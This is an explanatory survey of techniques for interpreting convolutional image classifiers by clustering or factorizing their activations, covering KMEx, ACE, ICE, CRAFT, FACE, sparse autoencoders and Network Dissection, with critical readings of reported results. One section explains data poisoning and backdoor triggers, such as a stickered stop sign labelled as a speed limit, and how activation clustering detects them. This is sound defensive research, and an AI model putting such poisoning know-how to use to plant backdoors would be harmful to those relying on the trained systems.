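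The user has to choose the number of clusters, $K$. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) points out that the algorithm always returns exactly as many clusters as requested, which gives a "(false) suggestion of success". The elbow method plots $J$ against $K$ and picks the point where the curve bends. In the example, $J$ is 15 for one cluster, 2 for two, 1 for three and 0 for four, so the bend is obvious. On real data it often isn't, and Schubert argues that the method lacks theoretical support and that reviewers should reject conclusions based on it. Boubekki and colleagues nevertheless suggest it as one way to choose $K$, another being to pick the value that works best for a later task. The second option seems safer, provided $K$ isn't then presented as the number of concepts in the network.

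### Classifier weights as prototypes

A self-explainable model classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, and the comparison also serves as the explanation. Researchers usually have to design and train such models specially. Boubekki and Clemmensen argue that an ordinary convolutional network with average pooling and a linear classifier is already one. Its prototypes are the class weight vectors $c_j$. It measures similarity with the dot product $h_r \cdot c_j$ and averages the similarities over positions to get the logit.

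The weight vectors are poor prototypes, even though the algebra is correct. A prototype should resemble the images it represents. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured this resemblance with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a ResNet-34, the average cosine between a class's weight vector and the averaged activation vectors of its own images was 0.48 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.46 on STL-10 (photographs in ten categories) and 0.51 on CUB-200 (200 species of birds). These values correspond to angles of about 60 degrees. On a two-dimensional plot of twenty sparrow species, the weight vectors were rarely near their own species.

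The small example suggests why the cosines are low. The weight vector (1, −1) has a cosine of 0.6 with the wheel centre. Its second weight is negative because grass counts against the class. Activations cannot be negative after a ReLU, so no activation vector could have a cosine above 0.71 with this weight vector. In general, a weight vector describes what distinguishes a class from the others, not what a typical member looks like. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would also change the cosines without changing any prediction. Low cosines therefore don't mean the classifier is bad, but they are a reason not to read its weights as descriptions of typical class members.

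A cluster centre is much closer to the data, since it is a mean of activation vectors. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) replaced the classifier with such centres. Their method, KMEx, keeps the trained encoder and runs k-means separately on the averaged activation vectors of each class, typically with five clusters per class. A new image gets the class of the nearest centre. To show what a centre stands for, KMEx displays the training images closest to it. With one centre per class, Boubekki and Clemmensen measured cosines of 0.79 to 0.93 between centres and images of the same class. The centres were also more similar than the classifier's weights to images of other classes, with cosines of 0.32 to 0.47 rather than about zero.

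Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx with a ResNet-34 on seven datasets, and its accuracy was always within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Every centre was the nearest one for at least some training images. In ProtoPNet, a network trained with prototypes built in, 61% of the prototypes for MNIST were never the closest to any training image, so a user who studied them would be looking at patterns that play no part in how the model sorts its training data.

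KMEx explains its own predictions well, but they are not the original network's predictions. Gautam and colleagues describe the result as another model, which computes its predictions from prototypes that the original did not have. The two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know why the original made a particular mistake, though hardly at all to someone willing to deploy the new model.

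### Joining several blocks into a segmentation map

KMEx clusters averaged vectors, so it cannot show which part of a bird resembles which prototype. Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore also cluster the vectors at individual positions, using either the last block alone or several blocks together. The blocks have grids of different sizes, so joining them takes some preparation:

1. Enlarge the feature maps to a common grid by interpolating between positions.
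2. Scale each block's vectors to length 1 and divide them by the block's number of channels.
3. Join the vectors at each position end to end. For the last three blocks of ResNet-34, this gives 128 + 256 + 512 = 896 numbers per position.
4. Run k-means on the joined vectors from the training images of each class, and pool the centres of all classes.
5. For a new image, assign each position to the nearest centre and colour it by cluster.

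The coloured grid is a segmentation map, which divides the image into regions with similar activations. Two regions can have the same colour without touching, as when background shows on both sides of a bird. The nearest training patches help a person identify what each colour represents. The map covers the whole image, including parts that had little effect on the logit.

The map also yields a prediction. The method counts the positions assigned to each class's clusters and picks the class with the highest count. These are the test accuracies for ResNet-34, in per cent:

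| Classifier | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| KMEx | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Cluster counts, last block | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Cluster counts, last three blocks | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

Using the more detailed map greatly reduces accuracy on the birds. Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute this to the earlier blocks, which make the information about classes less distinct. Step 2 probably contributes too. Scaling to length 1 already makes all blocks count equally, so dividing by 128, 256 and 512 then favours the earliest one. A given change in direction adds 16 times as much to the squared distance in the second block as in the fourth.

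An experiment by Boubekki and colleagues fits this explanation. Their method, NAVE, joins blocks in almost the same way. They used it with a ResNet-50 on STL-10 and trained a separate classifier on the share of each image that each cluster covered. With the last three blocks, accuracy was 86.2% when they applied both scaling steps, 90.2% when they only scaled the vectors to length 1, and 88.2% when they did neither. The effect on locating objects was small, though using both steps worked slightly better. The choice of scaling rule therefore affects where some of the boundaries in the segmentation map fall.

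### What accuracy from cluster counts shows

Counting clusters in the last block classifies 75.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.1% for the network. The network itself may recognize a bird by sorting patches into types and counting them, but the similar accuracy doesn't prove this. Boubekki and Clemmensen call convolutional networks "mechanistically analogous" to prototype models, but write that the good performance of cluster counts needs further investigation.

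The accuracy shows that the clusters keep most of the information about species in the last block, but we would expect this even if the network did nothing like clustering. The logit is an average of position scores, and replacing each vector with a nearby centre changes it only a little. Any fine enough division of the activation vectors would allow a good classifier. The labels also help, because the method fits a separate set of clusters for each class.

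ResNet-34 multiplies activations by weights, so a vector twice as long contributes twice as much to the logit. The counting method instead finds the nearest centre for each position, a step ResNet-34 doesn't have, and counts each position once, however strong its activations are.

Boubekki and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the cluster shares from a ResNet-50. On CUB-200, the forest reached 66.0% accuracy with clusters from the last two blocks and 61.6% with clusters from the last block alone, while the ResNet-50 itself reached 56.8%. Because the forest was more accurate, the network cannot have been classifying birds the same way. The encoder evidently contained information about species that the network's own classifier did not use.

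The 52.8% for three joined blocks also does not mean that the network makes little use of its second and third blocks, since it computes the fourth from them. A better test would compare the two procedures image by image, particularly where the network is wrong, or replace activation vectors with their cluster centres inside the network and see which logits change. Agreement on such a test would show that differences within a cluster hardly matter to the output. It still would not explain how the encoder produces the vectors, which takes nearly all of the computation.

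### What training does to the clusters

If clusters of activations reflect what a network has learned, they should change with its training. Boubekki and colleagues investigated this in the paper that introduced NAVE, an earlier version of which was titled *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*. They used a few clusters to divide each photograph into segments and checked whether one of the segments matched a labelled object. They counted a photograph as a success if the overlap between the box around the best segment and the object's true box covered more than half of their combined area. Because they chose the best segment by comparing it with the true box, the results overstate how well the method finds objects, as they acknowledge.

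Most of the comparisons used a small vision transformer. These are the success rates on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent:

| Training | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 7 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| DINO (training without labels) | 58.6 | 63.1 | 58.5 |

With five clusters, training on ImageNet raised the rate by 23.5 points. Training on STL-10 gave 44.2% and training on chest X-rays gave 42.8%, no better than random weights. SLIC, a program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour without using a network, reached 43.1%. Clusters from an untrained network therefore match objects about as well as patches of colour do, and improving on that requires training on suitable images.

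The benefit depends heavily on the number of clusters, though. With three clusters, the advantage of ImageNet training shrinks to 9.4 points, perhaps because a few large segments will overlap with large objects regardless of training. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the rate was 53.2% with three clusters, 61.2% with five and 44.1% with seven. On COCO, another collection of photographs, seven clusters were best. Comparing two networks at a single value of $K$ could easily be misleading.

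Boubekki and colleagues also studied a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital. For some of the networks, they added a small black box at a random place in every training image without pneumonia. When these networks received an X-ray with a box, one cluster spread over an area much larger than the box, while the clusters for the lungs stayed mostly intact. In networks trained without the boxes, adding a box to two test images changed the cluster map of only one.

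The comparison with networks that had never seen the boxes makes it likely that training caused the large cluster. But only two X-rays illustrate this, and the map does not show how much the cluster affects the diagnosis. Measuring that would require adding and removing the box and recording the output. The map can still draw attention to a shortcut that nobody suspected, and unlike the heatmap clusters that exposed the source tag on horse photographs, it doesn't require the shortcut to always be in the same place.

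### Grouping whole images

Neural activation patterns are groups of whole images that a layer responds to similarly. Bäuerle and colleagues developed them because researchers commonly look at the images that activate a single unit most strongly, which ignores combinations of units and all moderate activations. Their method summarizes each channel over all positions, scales the channels, and clusters the resulting vectors.

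They compared four summaries of a channel: its maximum, its minimum and maximum, its mean, and its mean with its standard deviation. Channel 1 in the running example has the activations 4, 3, 0 and 1, so its maximum is 4, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.6. If the channel were 2 everywhere in an image, its mean would still be 2, but its standard deviation would be 0. Adding the standard deviation therefore separates a strong pattern in a few places from a weaker one across the whole image.

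The choice of statistic changed the clusters in an early layer of Inception v3. With the maximum, the method grouped pictures of objects on artificial white backgrounds with pictures that merely contained white areas. With the mean, it split the white backgrounds into three groups, and adding the standard deviation brought most of them together in one. Each statistic captures different information about the same activations, and none of the resulting groupings is the true set of concepts in that layer.

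Bäuerle and colleagues rejected k-means because it requires fixing the number of clusters, $K$, in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has. They instead used HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and can leave isolated images ungrouped. It still needs a minimum group size, which they left at the default of five. It also generally found more groups when they supplied more images, so the number of groups depends partly on the sample.

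Their most useful finding came from a late layer of a ResNet-50 variant, where one group consisted of people holding fish. This led them to look at the ImageNet photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, and almost all of them showed someone holding the catch. The network might have learned to recognize the angler instead of the fish. The group shows that the layer represents these photographs similarly, but neither it nor the lopsided training data establishes what the prediction "tench" depends on. Finding that out would require testing the network on photographs of tench without people and of people without tench.

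Eight machine-learning practitioners named a selection of the groups and mostly agreed with one another. Bäuerle and colleagues caution that people can agree on a concept that does not reflect what the model detects, and recommend combining their method with other methods.

### Finding poisoned training data

In most of these studies nobody knows the correct clusters, so it is hard to tell whether a clustering is right. Poisoned training data are an exception. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker to a training set and label them as speed limits. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but reads any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. The sticker is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

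Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network gives real speed-limit signs and doctored stop signs the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible in its activations. They train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. Then, for each class separately, they reduce each activation vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis (which looks for statistically independent directions in data) and run k-means with two clusters.

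In the MNIST experiment, the trigger was a small pattern in the corner of the image, and each poisoned image was labeled as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, clustering the activations was 100% accurate.

K-means also splits a clean class in two, so the test needs a way to tell whether the smaller cluster is really poison. Chen and colleagues tried three:

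- **Relative size.** When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%.
- **Silhouette score.** This compares each vector's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one, and runs from −1 to 1. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored higher, but two scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
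- **Retraining.** They trained a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the images they had left out. It gave clean images mostly their original label and poisoned ones mostly the label of the class they had come from.

Retraining worked best, with a wide gap between clean and poisoned clusters in every case. It also gives the strongest evidence of the three methods, because it removes some of the data and shows what a network learns from the rest, while the other two only describe the shape of the clusters.

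Chen and colleagues found that k-means can separate poisoned from legitimate images even when the legitimate images in a class are varied. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters separated poison from legitimate digits with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class along its natural divisions. Their explanation is that the network never had to distinguish 7s from 8s and 9s, because they shared a label, but it did have to distinguish all of them from 4s, 5s and 6s. If that is right, activation clusters tend to follow the distinctions the network was trained to make, and two kinds of image can share a cluster simply because it was not trained to tell them apart.

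The test was less effective against later backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores did not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included backdoor samples.

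## Extracting the concepts of a class by segmentation and matrix factorization

Concept extraction tries to produce a short, ranked list of the visual patterns that matter when a network recognizes a class, such as basketball pictures, without anyone labelling the patterns beforehand. The methods take images of one class, find patterns that recur in the activations, and score how much each pattern affects the network's prediction of that class.

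### ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE and applied it to an Inception v3 network and 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Cut 50 training images into segments with SLIC, three times over: into about 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. The large segments tend to hold whole objects, and the small ones hold parts and textures.
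2. Enlarge every segment to the network's input size and fill the area around it with grey.
3. Run the segments through the network and record the activations of a late layer.
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, and keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
5. Drop clusters that have few members or whose segments come from only a few images. For example, one police van parked on a lawn can produce a whole cluster of grass.
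6. Rank the remaining clusters by their TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images whose logit would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept.

This starts with about 7,250 segments per class, of which at most 1,000 remain after step 4.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters make sense to people. About 30 participants saw six images at a time and had to find the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts people had labelled by hand. Participants also judged four segments of one concept more meaningful than four random segments in 95.6% of cases. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

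The clusters are coherent, at least after ACE discards the segments that fit them worst, but this doesn't show that the network uses them. To test that, the researchers assigned the segments of 1,000 new images to the nearest concepts and removed the concepts in order of importance. Without the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right. When shown only the top five, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. These effects are large, but important concepts may also cover more of the image. Removing other regions of the same size would show how much the size of the removed area matters.

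The players' jerseys were the most important concept for basketball, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked high, but the asphalt did not.

They then tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement, by placing segments of the class's four top concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network named the right class for more than 80% of these images, and for over half of the classes it did so for more than 40%. Guessing would give 0.1%. Pieces of basketball jersey were among the segments that worked, which is better evidence for a jersey shortcut than the count of training images. For such classes, the network evidently doesn't need the parts to be in their proper places. But when SLIC cuts an image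 into only 15 segments, a single segment can contain most of a lionfish, with its parts still in their proper arrangement.

### Objections to ACE

The enlarged segments are unlike anything in the training set. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, object that the filled-in background can influence the activations, so segments may cluster together partly because of their outlines. ACE also destroys information about size by enlarging segments to the same size. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, point out that in factory inspection a hole may be normal at one size and a defect at another.

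A second problem is that SLIC divides the image by colour, without using any information from the network. If the network responds to the boundary between a dark wing and a bright sky, SLIC will probably cut along that boundary and put half of the pattern in each segment. Posada-Moreno and colleagues instead cut images into squares, choose the squares with the highest Grad-CAM scores, and tile each one to fill the input. This keeps the original scale and makes the choice of region depend on the network. However, the tiled images still look unnatural, and the seams between tiles add edges.

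Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object instead that ACE goes from activations to concepts but offers no good way to go from the concepts back to a prediction, so nobody can measure how much the explanation leaves out. It could leave out a lot, since ACE discards at least 86% of the segments in step 4.

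### One formula for several methods

Matrix factorization makes the return journey possible. Let the rows of a matrix $A$ be $n$ activation vectors from images of one class, with one column for each of the $p$ channels. The aim is to approximate it with $k$ concept vectors, where $k$ is usually much smaller than $p$:

$$A \approx U V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, also called atoms, and together they form a dictionary. Each row of $U$ gives the coefficients for one activation vector, so that

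$$a_i \approx u_{i1} v_1 + u_{i2} v_2 + \dots + u_{ik} v_k .$$

In the 2023 paper that introduced strategic cluster graphs, Fel and colleagues showed that the main extraction methods all minimize the same squared error, $\lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and $UV^{\top}$. The methods differ only in their constraints on $U$ and $V$.

| Method | Constraint |
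|---|---|
| K-means (in ACE) | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and is otherwise zero |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No entry of $U$ or $V$ is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small neural network computes $U$ from $A$, and few entries in each row may differ from zero |

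The four positions of the running example, (4, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), illustrate the first three. As before, k-means with two clusters leaves a squared error of 2. PCA normally subtracts the average vector first, and then needs only one direction, proportional to (3, −2), to reduce the error to 1. That direction is efficient but hard to name, because it stands for "more wheel and less grass". NMF with two atoms can use (1, 0) for wheels and (0, 1) for grass, and reproduces all four vectors exactly by adding them in different amounts. (With only two channels, two atoms are always enough for that. In a real layer, $k$ atoms leave an error.)

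PCA may also miss patterns that never vary. If every picture of a dog shows a head, the head contributes little to the variation between pictures. And PCA's reconstructions can contain negative activations, which a layer ending in a ReLU never produces.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability |
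|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

To measure instability, they extracted concept vectors from different subsets of the images, matched the vectors across subsets, and compared their directions. Lower instability means the subsets gave more similar concepts.

NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA and is much more stable, which is why Fel and colleagues recommend it. The table also shows how much a short list of concepts leaves out. PCA has the smallest squared error possible for a given number of atoms, and its error is still about half the size of the activations. The NMF explanations aren't very short either. K-means uses one concept per vector, so its zero share of 0.95 implies about 20 concepts in total, of which NMF would use about 11 for a typical vector.

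The researchers repeated the comparison on earlier blocks of the network and found that the last block generally scored best. They also showed example concepts from a sparse autoencoder but did not include it in the numerical comparison.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

A good reconstruction does not show that the concept vectors are the right ones. Take just two activation vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 3). The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce both exactly, with coefficients (3, 1) and (1, 3). But the vectors themselves can also serve as atoms, with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1):

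$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both factorizations have zero error and no negative numbers. In the first, the concepts are "wheel" and "grass", and each position mixes the two. In the second, the concepts are "wheel with a little grass" and "grass with a little wheel", and each position contains only one. The atoms (1, 0) and (1, 3) would work too.

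The choice of dictionary affects the explanation. With the class weights (1, −1), the vector (3, 1) has a class score of 2. Under the first dictionary, the wheel contributes 3 and the grass contributes −1. Under the second, a single concept contributes the whole 2, and nothing counts against the class. Both explanations are equally consistent with the activations and the score.

More data can sometimes narrow the possible factorizations to one. The running example also contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), which are pure wheel and pure grass. No non-negative mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 3) can produce (4, 0), so with two atoms and no negative numbers, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only exact solution, apart from their order and scaling. We usually don't know whether photographs of a real class include such pure cases for every concept. If wheels never appear without some grass, the two cannot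 be separated this way.

The factorization can also depend on the algorithm's starting point. Finding the best non-negative factorization is computationally intractable in general, so programs start with initial values for $U$ and $V$ and improve each in turn until no small change improves the solution.

The stability figures do not resolve this. An algorithm may return the same dictionary every time because it always selects the same one of several equally good solutions. Comparing directions can also hide differences that matter. For example, the cosine between (1, 0) and (3, 1) is 0.95, which most people would take to mean that the two vectors are nearly the same.

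### ICE: factorizing every position

Zhang and colleagues called their method ICE. They collect the activation vectors at every position of the last feature map, for all images of a class, and factorize them with NMF. A position's coefficient for a concept shows how strongly the concept is present there, so each concept comes with its own heatmap. As in strategic cluster graphs, the logit splits into contributions from the concepts, here with the remainder written out (leaving out the bias):

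$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bar u_i \,(v_i \cdot c_j) + \bar e \cdot c_j .$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average coefficient of concept $i$ over the image, $c_j$ is the class's weight vector, and $\bar e$ is the average reconstruction error. The last term measures how much of the logit the concepts do not explain, a measure ACE could not provide.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of two ResNet-50 networks with their reconstructions and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF was slightly worse, and clustering was worst. With at least 30 concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF. The test was somewhat lenient because it considered only the top five classes for each image.

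They also tested how well 157 people could recognize the concepts. Each participant saw an image with one highlighted region and chose which of five concepts, shown as rows of example images, it belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
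| Inception v3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

People clearly found NMF's concepts easier to recognize than PCA's. The evidence for NMF over clustering is weaker, because that difference was statistically significant only for Inception v3. The comparison also used k-means on positions in place of ACE, and this substitute does not enlarge segments as ACE does.

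Participants judged their own understanding poorly. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, those who saw PCA's concepts reported 78% confidence but were right 38% of the time. Those who saw NMF's concepts were equally confident and right about twice as often. Users' confidence is therefore little evidence that they understood an explanation, and no evidence that the explanation is true of the network.

### CRAFT: crops and sub-concepts

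CRAFT also uses NMF, but on small rectangular crops instead of positions. Fel, Picard and their co-authors enlarge each crop to the input size and average its activations over all positions. They argue that this is safer than ACE's segments, because networks now commonly train on crops. They also choose images by the network's prediction instead of the correct label, so these include ones it misclassifies.

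They criticize ICE for tying concepts to a place in the image, so that grass at the top and grass at the bottom would count as different concepts. This criticism does not fit ICE's procedure, which puts the vectors from all positions into one matrix and ignores where they came from.

The "recursive" part of CRAFT deals with concepts that a person cannot make sense of. Late layers tend to merge different patterns from the same class, as the experiment with merged digits suggested. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficient for such a concept and factorizes them again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

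In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a benchmark that measures how much explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants study images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then guess its predictions for new images. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who received no explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations did not help.

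- **Husky or wolf**, where the classifier has a bias to discover: CRAFT scored 1.53, Grad-CAM 1.34 and ACE 1.15.
- **Leaves**, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart: CRAFT scored 1.15, the best heatmap methods 1.13 and ACE 1.05.
- **Red fox or kit fox**, where the network makes complicated errors: CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78. No method beat the group without explanations.

With CRAFT, people predicted the husky classifier's output correctly more than 90% of the time, an impressive gain over the 56 to 66% they managed without explanations. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over heatmaps is too small to mean much. The fox result suggests that concepts help most when a network follows one simple rule that a person can spot, and that they can distract people when it doesn't.

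The evidence for the sub-concepts was more modest. Participants had to pick out the one crop among five that came from another concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Other participants were right 61% and 67% of the time, a difference that was just statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the larger concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

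### FACE: preserving the predictions

NMF penalizes reconstruction errors only by their size, regardless of how much they change the class score. With class weights (1, −1), for example, an error of (0.5, 0.5) leaves the score unchanged, while an error of the same size, (0.5, −0.5), changes it by 1. A factorization can therefore approximate the activations closely and still lose information that the prediction depends on.

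Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, address this with an extra term:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(g(A)\,\Vert\, g(UV^{\top})\big).$$

Here $g$ turns activations into class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the predictions relative to the activations.

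The problem they describe is real. On images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, CRAFT's reconstructions preserved the prediction for only 40% of the pictures in the class "train". FACE preserved it for every picture in every class they tested. These are their averages for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class:

| Method | Squared error of activations | KL divergence of predictions | Deletion score |
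|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the most important concepts are removed. FACE has the best predictions and the worst reconstruction, which is an expected trade-off.

However, the new term probably did not produce these gains. When Bhusal and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.302 for every value from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$, and larger for every value above that. At $10^{-25}$ the term is far too small to have any effect, so it probably had almost none at $10^{-5}$, the value they used for ImageNet in later experiments. Increasing its weight further made the predictions less alike, the opposite of what the term is meant to do, which suggests that the optimization had trouble with it. FACE also uses a different optimizer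 from CRAFT, and that may explain much of the improvement. The simplest check would be to run FACE with $\lambda$ set to zero.

The results for CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, are more encouraging. With four classes and a much larger $\lambda$, the divergence was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT and 0.212 for ICE.

Even a perfect version of FACE would not make the concepts unique. The two dictionaries for (3, 1) and (1, 3) both reproduce the activations exactly, so their predictions are identical and the KL term is zero for both. Bhusal and colleagues report that FACE ranks a rabbit's body fur first where CRAFT ranks the head first, and they interpret this as closer to the network's true reasoning. The deletion scores support the narrower claim that removing FACE's top concepts does more damage. The researchers did not test whether people understand these concepts any better.

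### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far use a few dozen concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of atoms from all classes at once, often more atoms than the layer has channels, and represents each vector with only some of them. Researchers have mostly applied these autoencoders to language models and vision transformers, but *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained one on a convolutional network.

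The network was a ConvNeXt-Tiny that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature map has 7 by 7 positions and 768 channels. The autoencoder turns the activation vector $a$ at each position into 8,192 coefficients, and then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W a + b), \qquad \hat a = V u + b' .$$

Training minimizes the average squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$, plus 0.01 times the average coefficient. The second term pushes most coefficients towards zero.

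The autoencoder reproduced 99.78% of the variance in the activations of new images, but this does not by itself show that its atoms are informative. With 768 channels, a dictionary of 1,536 atoms could reproduce every vector perfectly by using one atom for the positive values and one for the negative values of each channel, which would reveal nothing new. If the atoms are informative, it is because of the sparsity.

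To interpret the atoms, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. Some atoms matched recognizable parts, such as the struts between biplane wings. One responded to the cabin windows of business jets and another to those of airliners. But an atom for the fairings under the wings also responded to various parts of the fuselage, and one for rear landing gear responded only on the Boeing 737, and sometimes to the engine instead. Sharma chose eight atoms for closer study partly because they were easy to interpret, so they do not show what share of all 8,192 are interpretable.

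An atom for "landing gear on a 737" may result from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary contains atoms of length 1 that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). It can represent the vector (3, 1) with the first two, whose coefficients add up to 4, or with the third alone, whose coefficient is about 3.2. The penalty is lower with the third. If a part and its surroundings often occur together, giving the combination its own atom can reduce the penalty in the same way, even if the network treats the two separately.

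It's also unclear how many of these atoms a second training run would find. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) cite earlier studies to warn that small changes to the sparsity, number of atoms, starting values or training schedule can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. They add that even random dictionaries can do about as well on automatic scores of interpretability. Their warning concerns sparse autoencoders in general, and Sharma's results, which come from a single autoencoder, cannot show how far it applies to ConvNeXt.

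Rocchi and colleagues propose checking a dictionary against concepts that people have labelled. For each labelled concept, a separate model learns a direction in activation space, and the dictionary passes for that concept if a few of its atoms, combined with non-negative weights, can reproduce the direction. In the two-channel example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass for a labelled "wheel" direction of (1, 0). The atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3) fail because reaching (1, 0) would require subtracting a multiple of (1, 3).

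This test can expose a dictionary that has missed something obvious, but a large dictionary can pass too easily, because one atom per channel is enough to build any non-negative direction. The number of atoms needed therefore also matters. The test also measures agreement with human categories, and a network could classify aircraft well without sharing those categories. Training several autoencoders from different starting values and interpreting only the atoms that recur would be a useful addition.

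## Matching single units to labelled image regions

Clustering and factorization find patterns in the activations, which a person then names. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead starts from images whose contents people have already outlined and named, and looks for units whose activations line up with those outlines. The aim is to measure how many units in a network match a concept that people recognize, without anyone inspecting each one.

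### From activations to a label

The images come from Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 pictures that Bau and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. It has labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

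The procedure for a unit $k$ is as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks by interpolating between positions, and mark the pixels that reach $T_k$. They form the unit's mask, $M_k$.
4. Compare $M_k$ with the mask $L_c$ of every concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them:

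$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

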